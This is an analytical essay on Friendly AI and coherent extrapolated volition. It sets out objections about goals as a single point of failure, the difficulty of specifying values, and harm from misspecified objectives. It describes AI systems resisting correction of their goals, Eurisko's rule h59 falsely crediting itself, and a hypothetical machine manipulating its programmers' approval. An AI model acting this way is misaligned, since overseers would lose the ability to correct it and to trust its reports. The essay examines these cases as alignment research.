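# Friendly AI and humanity's wishes: the single-point-of-failure objection, the problem of specifying the wishes, and the alternatives

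## What would it mean for a machine to follow humanity's wishes?

Friendly AI is a proposal for making very powerful artificial intelligence safe by giving it good goals from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), set out the design in 2001. He envisioned a machine that could rewrite and improve its own program and might therefore quickly surpass human ability by a wide margin. People could not count on restraining such a machine, so its goals would have to be good for humanity and stay good each time it rewrote itself. In 2004 he added that the machine should aim at whatever humanity would wish for if people knew more and had thought longer. He called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

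The proposal has faced two objections ever since. Critics, above all Mark Waser, object that it relies entirely on one goal, so a single mistake in finding or protecting that goal would ruin the whole design. Others point out that nobody knows how to specify what humanity wishes. Both objections depend on details of the design.

### One goal at the top

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined Friendly AI as AI that is advanced enough to make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The definition covers conduct and leaves the internal design open, so a Friendly AI need not have anything like human friendship. He did rule out designs that work only while the machine is unintelligent or misinformed, since a machine that keeps improving will soon be neither.

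His architecture is based on a distinction between supergoals, which the machine values for their own sake, and subgoals, which it values only because they help achieve other goals. A man opens his car door to get in, gets in to drive to work, and drives to work to earn money. If he loses his keys, he no longer needs to open the car door and catches the train instead, but his reason for going to work doesn't change.

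Worth flows backwards along predictions. If an event E makes some desirable state A likely, then E inherits a share of A's worth:

worth of E = (probability that E leads to A) × (worth of A)

In Yudkowsky's example, taking a certain action is worth 14.81 points more than not taking it, so an event with an 83% chance of leading to that action is worth 12.29 points. When the action's advantage later falls to 10.06, the event's value falls to 8.35. Nobody has to reprogram this subgoal, because its value comes entirely from a prediction about what it will lead to.

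Beliefs therefore matter as much as goals. A machine that wants a wet sponge, and believes that fire makes sponges wet, will set the sponge alight. That mistake is easy to put right, since a burnt sponge is evidence against the belief. A mistaken supergoal is a harder case: no experiment with sponges will show that wet sponges were the wrong thing to want. (Yudkowsky proposed separate machinery for correcting supergoals.)

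In a Friendly AI, friendliness is the only supergoal. Even self-improvement is a subgoal, worth pursuing because a more capable Friendly AI would do more good later. Aims that don't serve friendliness don't motivate the machine, so it doesn't need laws to hold it back, unlike the familiar robot with plans of its own. Yudkowsky warned programmers against making self-improvement a second supergoal with a high value, even if they want the young machine to spend more time improving itself and less helping whoever is nearby. He called this second supergoal an incorrect hack, because it treats as an end something the programmers themselves regard as a means.

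A single supergoal can be complex. The 2001 design treats part of the supergoal's content as unknown and has the machine keep learning about it. That content is meant to come from what humans have in common rather than from the programmers' personal opinions.

### Why the goal would last

A machine that can rewrite its program can presumably rewrite its goals. The standard argument that it would leave them unchanged comes from *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008). He expected advanced AI of any design to have several tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted", including protecting its utility function, the formula that scores how desirable each outcome is.

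The argument is that the machine evaluates a change to its own code as it would any other action, by predicting the results and scoring them against its current goal. A future version with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one, so the change scores badly and the machine rejects it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books from a malicious arsonist. Few changes would score worse against its original goal. The chess robot in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) resists even a milder change, being made to value checkers as well as chess, because time spent on checkers would leave less for chess.

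Omohundro listed some odd exceptions. A machine might have a goal that refers to the goal stored in its own memory, or might delete parts of a bulky goal that it never expects to use. It might also adopt a desire for revenge and let its rivals see it, to deter them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) develops this last kind of case, in which a machine can benefit from changing its goal if other agents can at least partly observe the change and treat the machine better as a result. Even then, the machine uses its old goal to judge whether the change is worthwhile.

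Whether the argument applies to a machine depends on how the machine is built. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, analyzed it mathematically for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. They found self-modification harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent without those features might swap its goal for an easier one, so an intelligent agent will not necessarily preserve its goals.

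Omohundro would reply that nearly every powerful system ends up as that type, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in circles and paying for the tickets. The example shows that inconsistency is wasteful, but it seems to give weaker support to the claim that almost any real system would modify itself to avoid the waste. The argument is also a deduction about idealised agents, made before anyone had a machine on which to test it.

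If a machine keeps its goal whenever it rewrites itself, a good goal would survive any number of rewritings, which is what Friendly AI needs. But a bad goal would survive too, and the machine would resist programmers who tried to repair the goal. Yudkowsky (2004) recalled in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that one of his first worries was that a machine that maximises a constant utility function will not let anyone tamper with it.

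### Smiles and commandments

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper separates three problems that are easy to confuse. Builders have to keep the machine's goal stable while it modifies itself, choose a goal worth having, and frame that goal so that the machine pursues what they meant instead of something that fits the description and wipes out the human species. He thought stability was relatively straightforward in theory, the choice of goal harder, and the framing "the hard part". Most public argument is about which goal to choose, and he thought this was because that question is the most fun to argue about.

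Simple targets can fail because of how they are framed. He suggested that a machine trained to make humans smile may acquire a goal that tiny smiley faces satisfy, and cover the solar system with them. A machine rewarded through a button that pleased users press may fill the solar system with ever larger records of total reward. The builders in both examples meant well, and their machines' goals may be stable.

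Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, extended the point to whole moral theories. They imagined an unstoppable, perfectly literal Golem Genie that enforces whatever principles its owner supplies. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each replaying one blissful moment. If told to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy human desires, it may find it easier to rewire people so that they want only to lie on the ground. Thought experiments like these show how much a short formula leaves out, but they do not show that a real machine would read its instructions as the genie does. The case against simple targets is only as strong as the assumption that it would.

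Lists of moral principles have a further weakness: even if the machine understands every word, they leave out most of what humans value. Yudkowsky pictured human values as a sum of many components, U₁ + U₂ + U₃ and so on, with hundreds of drives contributing. With luck, ten commandments might give the machine rough versions of the first ten, but it would completely disregard U₁₁ through U₂₄₅. His example was *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story in which robots protect people from all harm and leave them no liberty. He expected lists to do worse than this in practice, because the people who write them usually supply moral statements without the human emotions that give the statements their ordinary sense.

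Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone was fit to write the list. Most Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by something in the America of 2000, and some of what seems normal now may look like a crime later. A machine that protects its goals from change would make one generation's errors permanent. He wrote that if he had listed ten rights himself, he would have got at least three wrong. He also thought that programmers have no special moral standing. *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later list of his positions, rejects any AI that values "a bag of things that the programmers think are good ideas", and gives making people happy as an example of such a thing.

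He proposed giving the machine a way to consult human judgement. People use that judgement when they look at a list of principles and notice that liberty is missing. A machine that could consult it directly would not need a complete list.

### Fred and the two boxes

What people ask for can differ from what they want, because they may be mistaken about the facts. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he said without helping him. Fred's decision is to ask for box A, but his volition, which is what he would choose without the mistake, is box B.

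A helper that knows Fred's volition must still decide how to serve it. It could tell him where the diamond is, open the boxes, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him choose badly and learn from it. Yudkowsky thought that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, other people should leave the decision to him, because people are poor judges of each other's deeper wishes and too inclined to meddle. He wanted different precautions for a machine with the powers of a genie. If Fred ignores its warning and insists on a fatal wish, a genie that obeys him has, on this view, more or less murdered him. This would let a machine overrule Fred in a situation where Yudkowsky wanted people to defer to him, which is a large step.

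In a harder version of the example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. Giving him one missing fact would no longer be enough for him to answer well. He would need years of education and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and the process might turn him into any of several different people. Still, some of his present wishes are relevant. For example, he would not want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he has never seen one.

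Yudkowsky called working out such an answer "extrapolation". The machine would model each person in as much detail as the task required and predict what that person would think after learning more, or after fifty more years of growing up. Under CEV, the machine would do this for everyone alive and act on the wishes that the extrapolated people share. How it would weigh their disagreements is a separate problem. Muehlhauser and Helm place CEV in an existing family of philosophical theories, according to which what is good for people is what they would want under ideal conditions. Yudkowsky named four such conditions.

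The machine would work out what people would want if they "knew more", as in the case of Fred and the boxes, and "thought faster", a phrase he stretched to include thinking better. For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought would see and prefer a neat method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.

The next condition is that people "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting others. In fact, Fred hates Steve and made up the justification afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If he were less hateful, he would be horrified at the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition. This standard comes from Fred, so if he had no wish to be less hateful, the condition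 would give the machine no reason to discount his hatred.

The last condition is that people "had grown up farther together". People form their views with others, so a model of someone deciding alone would represent a different person. The extrapolation therefore has to include argument and influence between people, though humanity may prefer to exclude some influences, such as the most appealing trash television. Muehlhauser and Helm, who favoured the general approach, thought this condition especially vulnerable.

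### Spread, muddle and distance

An extrapolation can go wrong in more than one way, and Yudkowsky named three quantities that the machine would have to track, though he admitted they were ad hoc. One of them, spread, is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, depending on events that nobody can foresee, that person's volition has spread. Someone who has not decided what kind of person to become may have a lot of it, because many later choices depend on that decision.

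Muddle is self-contradiction: someone who would refuse the banana if it came, and complain if it did not.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as he is now. Fred's preference for box B is a short distance away because he would agree as soon as he heard the facts. His volition to spare Steve is at medium distance. At a much greater distance, our remote descendants might attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons no one alive today could follow. Distance is a problem for the whole project because the further the machine extrapolates, the more ignorance it may remove and the less anyone can check the result.

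### A way of asking

Yudkowsky presented CEV as a starting procedure, or initial dynamic, whose purpose was "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". He did not intend it as permanent government by an all-seeing machine, though it can look like that. Once the procedure had a workable estimate of humanity's volition, it could use that estimate to determine what, if anything, should replace it. The answer might be a better method of extrapolation, a legislature, a constitution, or no Friendly AI of any kind. Yudkowsky left out his own favourite ideas, such as a small set of background rules that everyone could learn, because they were guesses, and if humanity wanted them the procedure should be able to find that out.

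This means the programmers don't have to be perfect, but they still have to write a first definition of "what humanity wants" that is good enough to improve on. Yudkowsky accepted that different satisfactory first definitions might lead to different final ones, and that the decision to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

Yudkowsky also did not say how to write that first definition. CEV was a statement of aim, and the paper contains no algorithm for achieving it. At the step where the machine would turn its knowledge of Fred into an account of Fred's volition, Yudkowsky wrote that it does "something complicated". He knew that calling a program a volition-extrapolating dynamic does not prove that it is one, since someone could give the same name to a program that replaced Fred with a potted plant and decoded the waving of its leaves. Of the three problems he had separated, CEV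 addresses the choice of goal and leaves the technical work on the other two to be done elsewhere.

In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), Yudkowsky called the text obsolete and said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. Eight years after the paper, Muehlhauser and Helm still listed four open questions: which extrapolation method to use, whose values to extrapolate, how far those values would converge, and whether any computer could do the calculation.

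## Why is a single goal called a single point of failure?

Engineers call a part a single point of failure if its failure alone makes the whole system fail, as with the only engine on an aeroplane. In 2016 Mark Waser and David Kelley applied the phrase to Friendly AI, where every action gets its value from one supergoal. If that goal is wrong or is replaced, the machine has no other goal that could count against its actions.

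Waser had been arguing against the design for some years. In 2011 the AGI Conference, a meeting on artificial general intelligence, accepted his paper *Rational Universal Benevolence: Simpler, Safer, and Wiser than "Friendly AI"*. Waser (2014) states the objection briefly in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*. He shares Yudkowsky's fear that a badly designed machine could threaten humanity's existence, but he doubts that a hierarchy of goals with Friendliness at the top would prevent this.

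He wrote that such a hierarchy will work only if nothing outside the machine interferes with it, and if somebody can guarantee that the supergoal does not contradict itself and cannot be replaced by accident or malice. Even if all these conditions held, and Friendliness meant what he thinks morality is, he found the design far too dangerous because it leaves no room for diversity. He also complained that the machine has to work out the content of a goal it is already supposed to obey. Another part of the objection is that everyone would depend on one untested plan.

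These complaints concern different parts of the design:

| Strand of the objection | Where the single point lies |
|---|---|
| The supergoal must not contradict itself | The goal |
| The machine must discover the content of a goal it already obeys | The goal |
| The supergoal needs protection from error and attack | The mechanism that guards the goal |
| There is no diversity of agents | The agent, which has no peers |
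| One untested plan carries everyone | The agent, which acts for everybody, and the theory behind its goal |

Having a single goal, a single layer of protection and no peers are separate weaknesses, and fixing one can leave the others in place. Ten machines from ten laboratories that all pursue the same mistaken idea of what humanity wishes still have only one goal among them. If one machine keeps ten goals in a single badly protected file, an intruder who gets into the file can change all ten. The lack of peers is a slightly different kind of weakness. It does no harm by itself, but it means that nobody can step in if the goal or its protection turns out to be worse than the builders thought.

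No engineer meets Waser's demand for guarantees. Taken literally, it would rule out any machine with any goal, including those he wants to build. A more reasonable version of the objection is that each part might fail and the design has no backup.

### A goal the machine has to discover

A contradiction in the supergoal would do more damage than a contradiction between subgoals. Suppose a medical machine has two subgoals, to save its patients' time and to explain every treatment fully. When they conflict, the machine can work out which better serves the supergoal. But if the supergoal both favours and forbids an action, the machine has no higher goal by which to resolve the conflict. The conflict also passes to every subgoal, because subgoals get their value from the supergoal.

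People want incompatible things, so contradiction is a serious worry for a goal made out of human wishes. Waser pointed out that Yudkowsky was not sure people's wishes would fit together after extrapolation. The definition of CEV that Waser quotes covers only cases "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". This restriction should keep out many contradictions, but it does so by discarding wishes, and nobody knows how many would be left.

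Waser was more scathing about the plan to have the machine find out what Friendliness consists of. The machine must not violate Friendliness during the search, even though it does not yet fully know what would violate it. Suppose the quickest way to learn what people value is to put them through painful choices and watch what they do. The search is meant to settle questions such as whether the machine may do that. Waser could not understand how Yudkowsky failed to see "the potential for disaster", and he wondered whether the plan was a ruse to delay work on machine intelligence until somebody solved an impossible problem.

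The suspicion about motives adds nothing to the argument. The circularity is a fair point, but people manage a similar problem. A new nurse has to give good care while she is still learning what good care is, and she can do it because she starts with a rough idea of it and knows some things she must never do. Yudkowsky's machine would also start with a rough idea, though he had not written one. His proposal depends on whether that idea would be good enough to keep the machine's search harmless.

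Both sides agree that such a goal is hard to write. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) also warned of this in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposed safeguards, citing psychological experiments in which people were unaware of some of their own values. Kaj Sotala worked at Yudkowsky's institute, so the warning did not come only from outsiders.

However, they did not conclude that the machine should stay out of the search. They picked out two approaches as the most promising in the long term: value learning, in which a machine learns what people value, and an architecture modelled on the human mind, which is closer to Waser's own preference. If people do not fully know their own values, any list they write for the machine will have gaps too, so Waser's complaint does not obviously favour a goal whose content the programmers fix in advance.

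### Eurisko's best rule

Even a correct goal is useless if something overwrites or bypasses it. As evidence that this happens, Waser cites Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko invented heuristics, or rules of thumb for making discoveries, and gave each one a numerical score for its value.

One of the first rules the program invented, h59, quickly reached a score of 999, almost the highest possible. Lenat was excited but could not see what the rule was doing so well. He monitored it and found that whenever the program produced a highly rated conjecture, h59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it could receive credit without contributing anything.

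Lenat found this sort of trick very hard to prevent. The rules had full access to the program's code, so they could reach any safeguard he wrote into it. In the end he put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it.

A second fault appeared during what Lenat called an ill-advised experiment, when Eurisko came up with a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. One of the first rules Eurisko deleted was this one, which solved the problem. If it had deleted the rules in a different order, it might have lost much of what it had learned.

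Waser concluded that systems able to modify all of themselves are "unavoidably problematical". He argued that people are prone to greed and addiction, but that guilt and shame, which they cannot simply edit, usually save them. He wanted machines to have similar moral emotions that they could not rewrite and that would overrule their calculations.

One program from 1983 is weak evidence for "unavoidably". Eurisko also seems to have been a different kind of system from the one Yudkowsky described. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that h59 had the foresight that Everitt and colleagues found necessary for harmless self-modification. The program kept the rule because it happened to score well. So Eurisko does not refute the argument that a far-sighted machine would protect its goal. It is better evidence that a program can become good at exploiting its own scoring long before it has that foresight.

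As Lenat described it, h59 corrupted Eurisko's record of which rules were serving its stated purpose but left the purpose itself unchanged, so protecting the goal alone would not have stopped h59.

Lenat's remedy is also a single mechanism, and a flaw in the protected code would expose everything that depends on it. Yudkowsky had written in 2001 that sealing off the goal system would not work in the long term, and he relied instead on the machine wanting to keep its goal. Waser quoted this remark but disagreed with its conclusion. Yet the emotions he proposed for the machine, such as guilt and shame, would also need to be sealed off. If a machine that keeps growing more intelligent will eventually get past any barrier, it could tamper with those emotions. If some barriers hold, the builders of a Friendly AI could put one around the supergoal. Eurisko is better evidence for Waser's claim that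 the goal needs protection than for his choice of protection.

It is also unclear how much of the disagreement is about the hierarchy itself. The post *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* proposes putting three cooperative goals into Yudkowsky's own architecture and claims the result would be a Friendly AI.

### A machine without peers

Waser would object to a lone machine even if its goal and its guard were guaranteed. Citing Scott Page's work on diversity in groups, he claimed that many different agents do better than a single immense one. He thought that a very fast machine leaves little time to detect and correct its errors, and that a very large one may have trouble keeping its parts consistent with each other. He expected an agent more powerful than any other to do a community far more harm than good, and compared it with today's giant corporations and with governments that serve a few selfish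 people.

The comparison is suggestive, but corporations and governments have rivals, and other people can still resist them. A machine without peers would be a more extreme case of concentrated power.

This part of the objection goes back to 2008, when Waser argued that any machine with enough foresight would cooperate, because those who never help others soon face an angry crowd. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman replied in 2010 that a sufficiently powerful machine need not fear the crowd. Waser then argued instead that diversity is better anyway, so sociability will eventually win whether or not anyone can threaten the machine. He admitted that few people agree with this, and that a badly designed machine could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. That is a large concession, because a very powerful machine may not need long.

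Whether anyone can choose diversity depends partly on how fast a self-improving machine might pull ahead. If Yudkowsky was right about the speed, Friendly AI has to cope with a machine that has no peers, and people who refuse to build a lone Friendly machine may get a lone machine with some other goal. If he was wrong, there may be many powerful machines whatever he recommends, and a plan designed for a single machine would not suit that situation.

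Sotala and Yampolskiy listed several ways a sudden jump might happen. Someone might make a conceptual breakthrough that lets an AI run on far less hardware, AIs might use fast computers to develop faster ones, or they might pass a threshold beyond which their software improves itself rapidly. Even an AI that cost a great deal to develop would be cheap to copy, and every copy would start with the same goal and the same flaws. A large population of copies would therefore have very little diversity, so the number of machines is a poor guide to whether the single point of failure has gone.

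They also described a slower route, in which people hand over more and more decisions to machines until the machines become very difficult to replace, even if they no longer obey. Waser's advice fits this case better, because a gradual change would give people time to keep several different kinds of machine in use, while a sudden jump might not.

### Betting on an untested theory

In a 2012 assessment of the Singularity Institute, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to relying on an untested plan. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a hugely powerful machine, and that a hundred highly qualified people had checked a formal argument that the machine's goal was Friendly and found no mistake. He thought that letting the machine reshape the world would still have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster.

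His reason was that the theory might be wrong in many places. The proof might contain an error, or the formal definition of safety might differ from what the programmers had in mind. The definition might also match what they had in mind and turn out to be terrible in a way none of them had foreseen. Or the goal might be sound but the machine's picture of the world mistaken. He argued that complex plans usually fail unless people can try them and adjust them, and this one could not be fully tested before it was used.

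Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his pessimism, so the 90% figure is a guess. But if everyone's future is at stake, a much smaller chance that the theory is wrong would be reason enough not to switch the machine on. The risk depends on how many of these errors Yudkowsky's proposed checks on the procedure would catch.

Waser worried about accidents and attackers that get past the guard. But in Karnofsky's scenario, the guard can work perfectly and protect the wrong goal, in which case a stronger guard makes things worse.

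The post *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* made a similar point using Yudkowsky's own ideas. He wrote a good deal about logical uncertainty, the idea that a reasoner should assign probabilities even to purely mathematical claims. According to the post, the same caution applies to a proof of Friendliness, which may be wrong. The post also predicted that any working machine would stray far from the mathematical ideal behind it. If so, even a flawless proof about the ideal might not cover the machine that people built.

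### A billion rewritings

Yudkowsky replied that, by his analysis, failure was certain without some very demanding precautions, and he had not thought of any way to do without them. He said this, rather than perfectionism, was why his institute asked for perfect safety. He also said he did not know how to make a loose collection of self-modifying heuristics Friendly while its intelligence was rising rapidly. Eurisko was a small example of such a collection.

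His case depends on how small risks add up. Suppose that a machine rewrites itself n times, and that each rewriting has the same independent probability p of damaging its goal. The goal survives one rewriting with probability 1 − p and survives all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it fails somewhere along the way is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over a billion rewritings, a risk of one in a billion per rewriting gives a total risk of about 63%, while a risk of one in a trillion gives about 0.1%. To keep the total below 1%, the builders would have to reduce the risk per rewriting to roughly one in a hundred billion.

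Testing alone could hardly establish that a risk was so small, because someone would have to watch trillions of rewritings without a failure to be confident that fewer than one in a trillion goes wrong. Yudkowsky therefore wanted something like mathematical proof at each step, a demand many of his critics thought extravagant. His demand seems right if the machine really does rewrite itself a billion times and nobody can repair a damaged goal afterwards.

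The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which they may not be. If the machine checks every rewriting with the same software, a flaw in that software may make many rewritings go wrong together, while sound software may keep them all safe. The danger then depends more on the chance that the software was flawed from the start than on the number of rewritings.

A mistake in the theory of Friendliness works in the same way. Let q be the probability that the theory is wrong and the machine has a bad goal before it rewrites anything. The total chance of failure is then

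q + (1 − q) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

If q is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and each of the billion rewritings has a one-in-a-trillion risk, the total risk is about 10.1%. Perfect rewriting would lower it only to 10%. Nearly all of the risk comes from the theory, and more careful self-modification can't remove that part.

Yudkowsky's arithmetic mostly restates Waser's worry instead of answering it. Waser said that the design needs a guarantee against the loss of its goal, and the arithmetic shows how close to a guarantee it would have to come. Unlike Waser, Yudkowsky concluded that builders should find a method that meets this standard, but the arithmetic does not show that such a method exists. It also has no bearing on whether the goal was right in the first place, which was Karnofsky's point, or on whether a machine should be without peers.

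The calculation is also a problem for Waser, because his machines would improve themselves too and would face the same accumulating risk in any part they could rewrite. Having more machines does not remove the risk. If ten independent machines each have a 0.1% chance of losing their goals, the chance that at least one does is about 1%, while the chance that all ten do is negligible. Whether ten machines are safer than one therefore depends on whether the other nine could stop the one that went wrong.

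## How much harm could a small error in the goal do?

In the arithmetic of rewritings, a goal is either sound or lost. But a goal might also be nearly right, containing most of what people value and missing one thing. Yudkowsky thought the builders of a Friendly AI could not safely make even a few mistakes in its goal. If a nearly right goal led to a nearly good future instead, Waser's worry about relying on one goal would be much weaker.

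### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that losing a single component of human values can make the future worthless. He imagined a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. This mind might find the best experience available and replay it until the end of time.

He gave two similar cases. A mind might value the feelings of discovery, love and friendship without caring whether anything real lay behind them, so it would feel that it had helped a friend without having helped anyone. Or it might value real discoveries but not experience, and make them in a universe with no one to enjoy them. He wasn't sure the second case was possible, because consciousness still confused him. *In Praise of Boredom*, another of his essays, puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of qualities whose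 loss would remove most of the future's expected value.

Yudkowsky argued that a very intelligent mind would not necessarily work out for itself that repetition is pointless, because human boredom is an accident of evolution. Any efficient agent explores its options for a while, then sticks to the best one it has found once further searching is unlikely to turn up a better one. An agent can be extremely good at this without wanting novelty for its own sake.

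*Complexity of value*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, compares human values to a phone number. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach a person 90% similar to their friend. The comparison assumes what it is meant to show, which is that a small error in the goal ruins the result. Small errors do ruin phone numbers, but a soup made without pepper is still close to the intended soup. Yudkowsky said that only some omissions would be fatal, and his examples don't give a general way to tell which.

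### Two goods and one unit of resources

Suppose people care about two goods, x and y, which share one unit of resources, so x + y = 1. The machine's goal includes only x, so the machine moves all of y's resources to x. How much harm this does depends on how the two goods combine to make people's lives go well.

If welfare is √x + √y, and x and y sum to 1, an even split gives the most welfare, about 1.41. If x is 1 and y is 0, welfare falls to 1. People lose about 29% of the welfare they could have had, which is bad but not a catastrophe.

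If welfare is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, an even split is again best and gives −1.39. (Only changes in welfare matter, not its sign.) But as y approaches zero, ln y falls without limit, and so does welfare.

| Share left for y | Welfare as √x + √y | Welfare as ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.41 | −1.39 |
| 10% | 1.26 | −2.41 |
| 1% | 1.09 | −4.62 |
| 0.01% | 1.01 | −9.21 |
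| 0% | 1.00 | no lower limit |

The machine makes the same mistake in both columns, but the columns differ in whether more of x can make up for the loss of y. Two kinds of fruit juice are probably like the first column, and food and breathable air like the second. If the goods were perfect substitutes, so that welfare was x + y, leaving one out of the goal would do no harm.

So the proportion of human values that the builders include is a poor guide to safety. A goal that leaves out half of what people value may do little harm if the other half can replace it, but leaving out one irreplaceable thing may ruin everything. The table also shows that the harm depends on how far the machine pursues its goal. If it stops while y still has a tenth of the resources, people are worse off under either formula but have not lost everything.

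### The general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a more general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, the world has L attributes that people care about, and the machine's score depends on only J of them. More of any attribute is always better for people, but every attribute uses up resources, and each has a minimum level. The machine changes the world step by step and eventually reaches the highest score it can.

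They showed that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is short. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to improve an attribute the score includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

Reaching the floor may be harmless, as with fruit juice. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is ruinous. Let U(s) be people's welfare in state s, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that the state is physically possible. For every level of welfare u, the set

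{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

must be compact. Loosely, this means that if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. The floor of at least one omitted attribute must also be low enough. When both conditions hold, welfare eventually drops below u, however low u is, and whatever route the machine takes. Without compactness the guarantee fails, because there is then some incomplete score that a machine could maximise while welfare kept returning to a tolerable level.

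The two-goods example fits this result. With square roots, welfare stays at 1 or above even when y falls to zero, whereas with logarithms there is effectively no limit to how far a fall in y can lower welfare. In this model, a goal that includes fifty attributes is no safer than one that includes two if it omits an irreplaceable fifty-first.

Diminishing returns can lead to the dangerous case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the welfare gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources this uses. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as people get more of each attribute, the set is compact, given some further technical assumptions. The machine keeps increasing something people hardly need any longer by reducing things they need more and more.

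The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. People care about four attributes, which are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers score the system only on revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the score includes. If no attribute can go below zero, the best possible total is 20, and a system that puts everything into two attributes ends at about 14. The loss is limited here, but the early rise is worrying because designers who judged the system by its first results would think it was working.

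It is unclear how much the theorem proves about real machines. One referee, in a review NeurIPS published with *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), thought that the assumptions largely built in the conclusion. In the referee's paraphrase, pushing optimization arbitrarily far must ruin welfare unless there is a way to do so without ruining it. Another referee doubted that a fixed list of numbers could capture human preferences at all. Both criticisms are fair. The theorem explains what would make an omission ruinous, but leaves open how many human values would be ruinous to omit. Some probably would be, though it would be surprising if all of them were.

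Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also looked for ways to avoid the damage. One way is to make the machine leave every attribute outside its score as it was. A referee pointed out that if the height of a growing tree is one of these attributes, the machine will have to keep cutting the tree back. Another way is to let people replace the score at regular intervals, as long as the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than they can react. This works in the model, but people have to know which attributes matter most to them at each stage, and the machine must not hinder them from replacing the score.

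### Would an intelligent machine notice?

All of this assumes that the machine keeps following its score even when the results are absurd. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that no truly intelligent machine would do so. His title refers to a popular scenario in which a machine told to make people happy puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system, over their protests.

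The dispute goes back to 2001, when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested that simple machines could learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that engineers could then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their values. *Magical Categories* quotes this proposal. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard objected that the machine would have to be intelligent enough to take control of the galaxy and yet unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

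Loosemore turned this complaint into an argument about consistency. An intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it often has to cut its reasoning short. If it concluded that kindness requires a forced drip, and its programmers told it that something had gone badly wrong, it would have excellent evidence of a mistake. To carry on, it would have to assume that its conclusions could not be wrong while knowing that they could. Loosemore called this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thought that a machine built on it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

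Loosemore also thought that programmers could add code to check each plan against what they say they meant. Yudkowsky had considered this and worried that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore asked why the machine had not checked with them before rewiring them. In a longer version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he accused Yudkowsky of designing the imaginary machine to fail by ranking efficiency above everything else.

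He has a point, since a rule to ask before acting is different from a goal of getting as much approval as possible. But somebody still has to write the rule, and it has to cover cases where the machine deceives the programmers, wears them down, or operates on their brains. That requires specifying what honest approval is, which is a smaller version of the problem the rule was meant to solve.

Loosemore's preferred design has no single written goal. Many simple elements weakly constrain each other and settle into the state that best satisfies most of these constraints. He called this swarm relaxation and expected it to rely much less on "explicit, single-point-of-failure encoding of goals". In such a system, the dopamine drip might satisfy some constraints that favour happiness but violate many others to do with consent, fear and what people say they want. As evidence that the design works,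 he cited about seven billion humans as working examples, but humans are also capable of great cruelty, so this evidence is only partly reassuring.

The usual reply is that a machine can understand what people meant without caring about it. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replies to Loosemore that Yudkowsky's machine listens to the protests and realises that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but continues because nobody programmed it to want what its programmers want. Similarly, a call-centre worker paid by the call may know that the company wants satisfied customers and still hurry them off the phone.

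I think the disagreement comes down to what the protests are evidence about.

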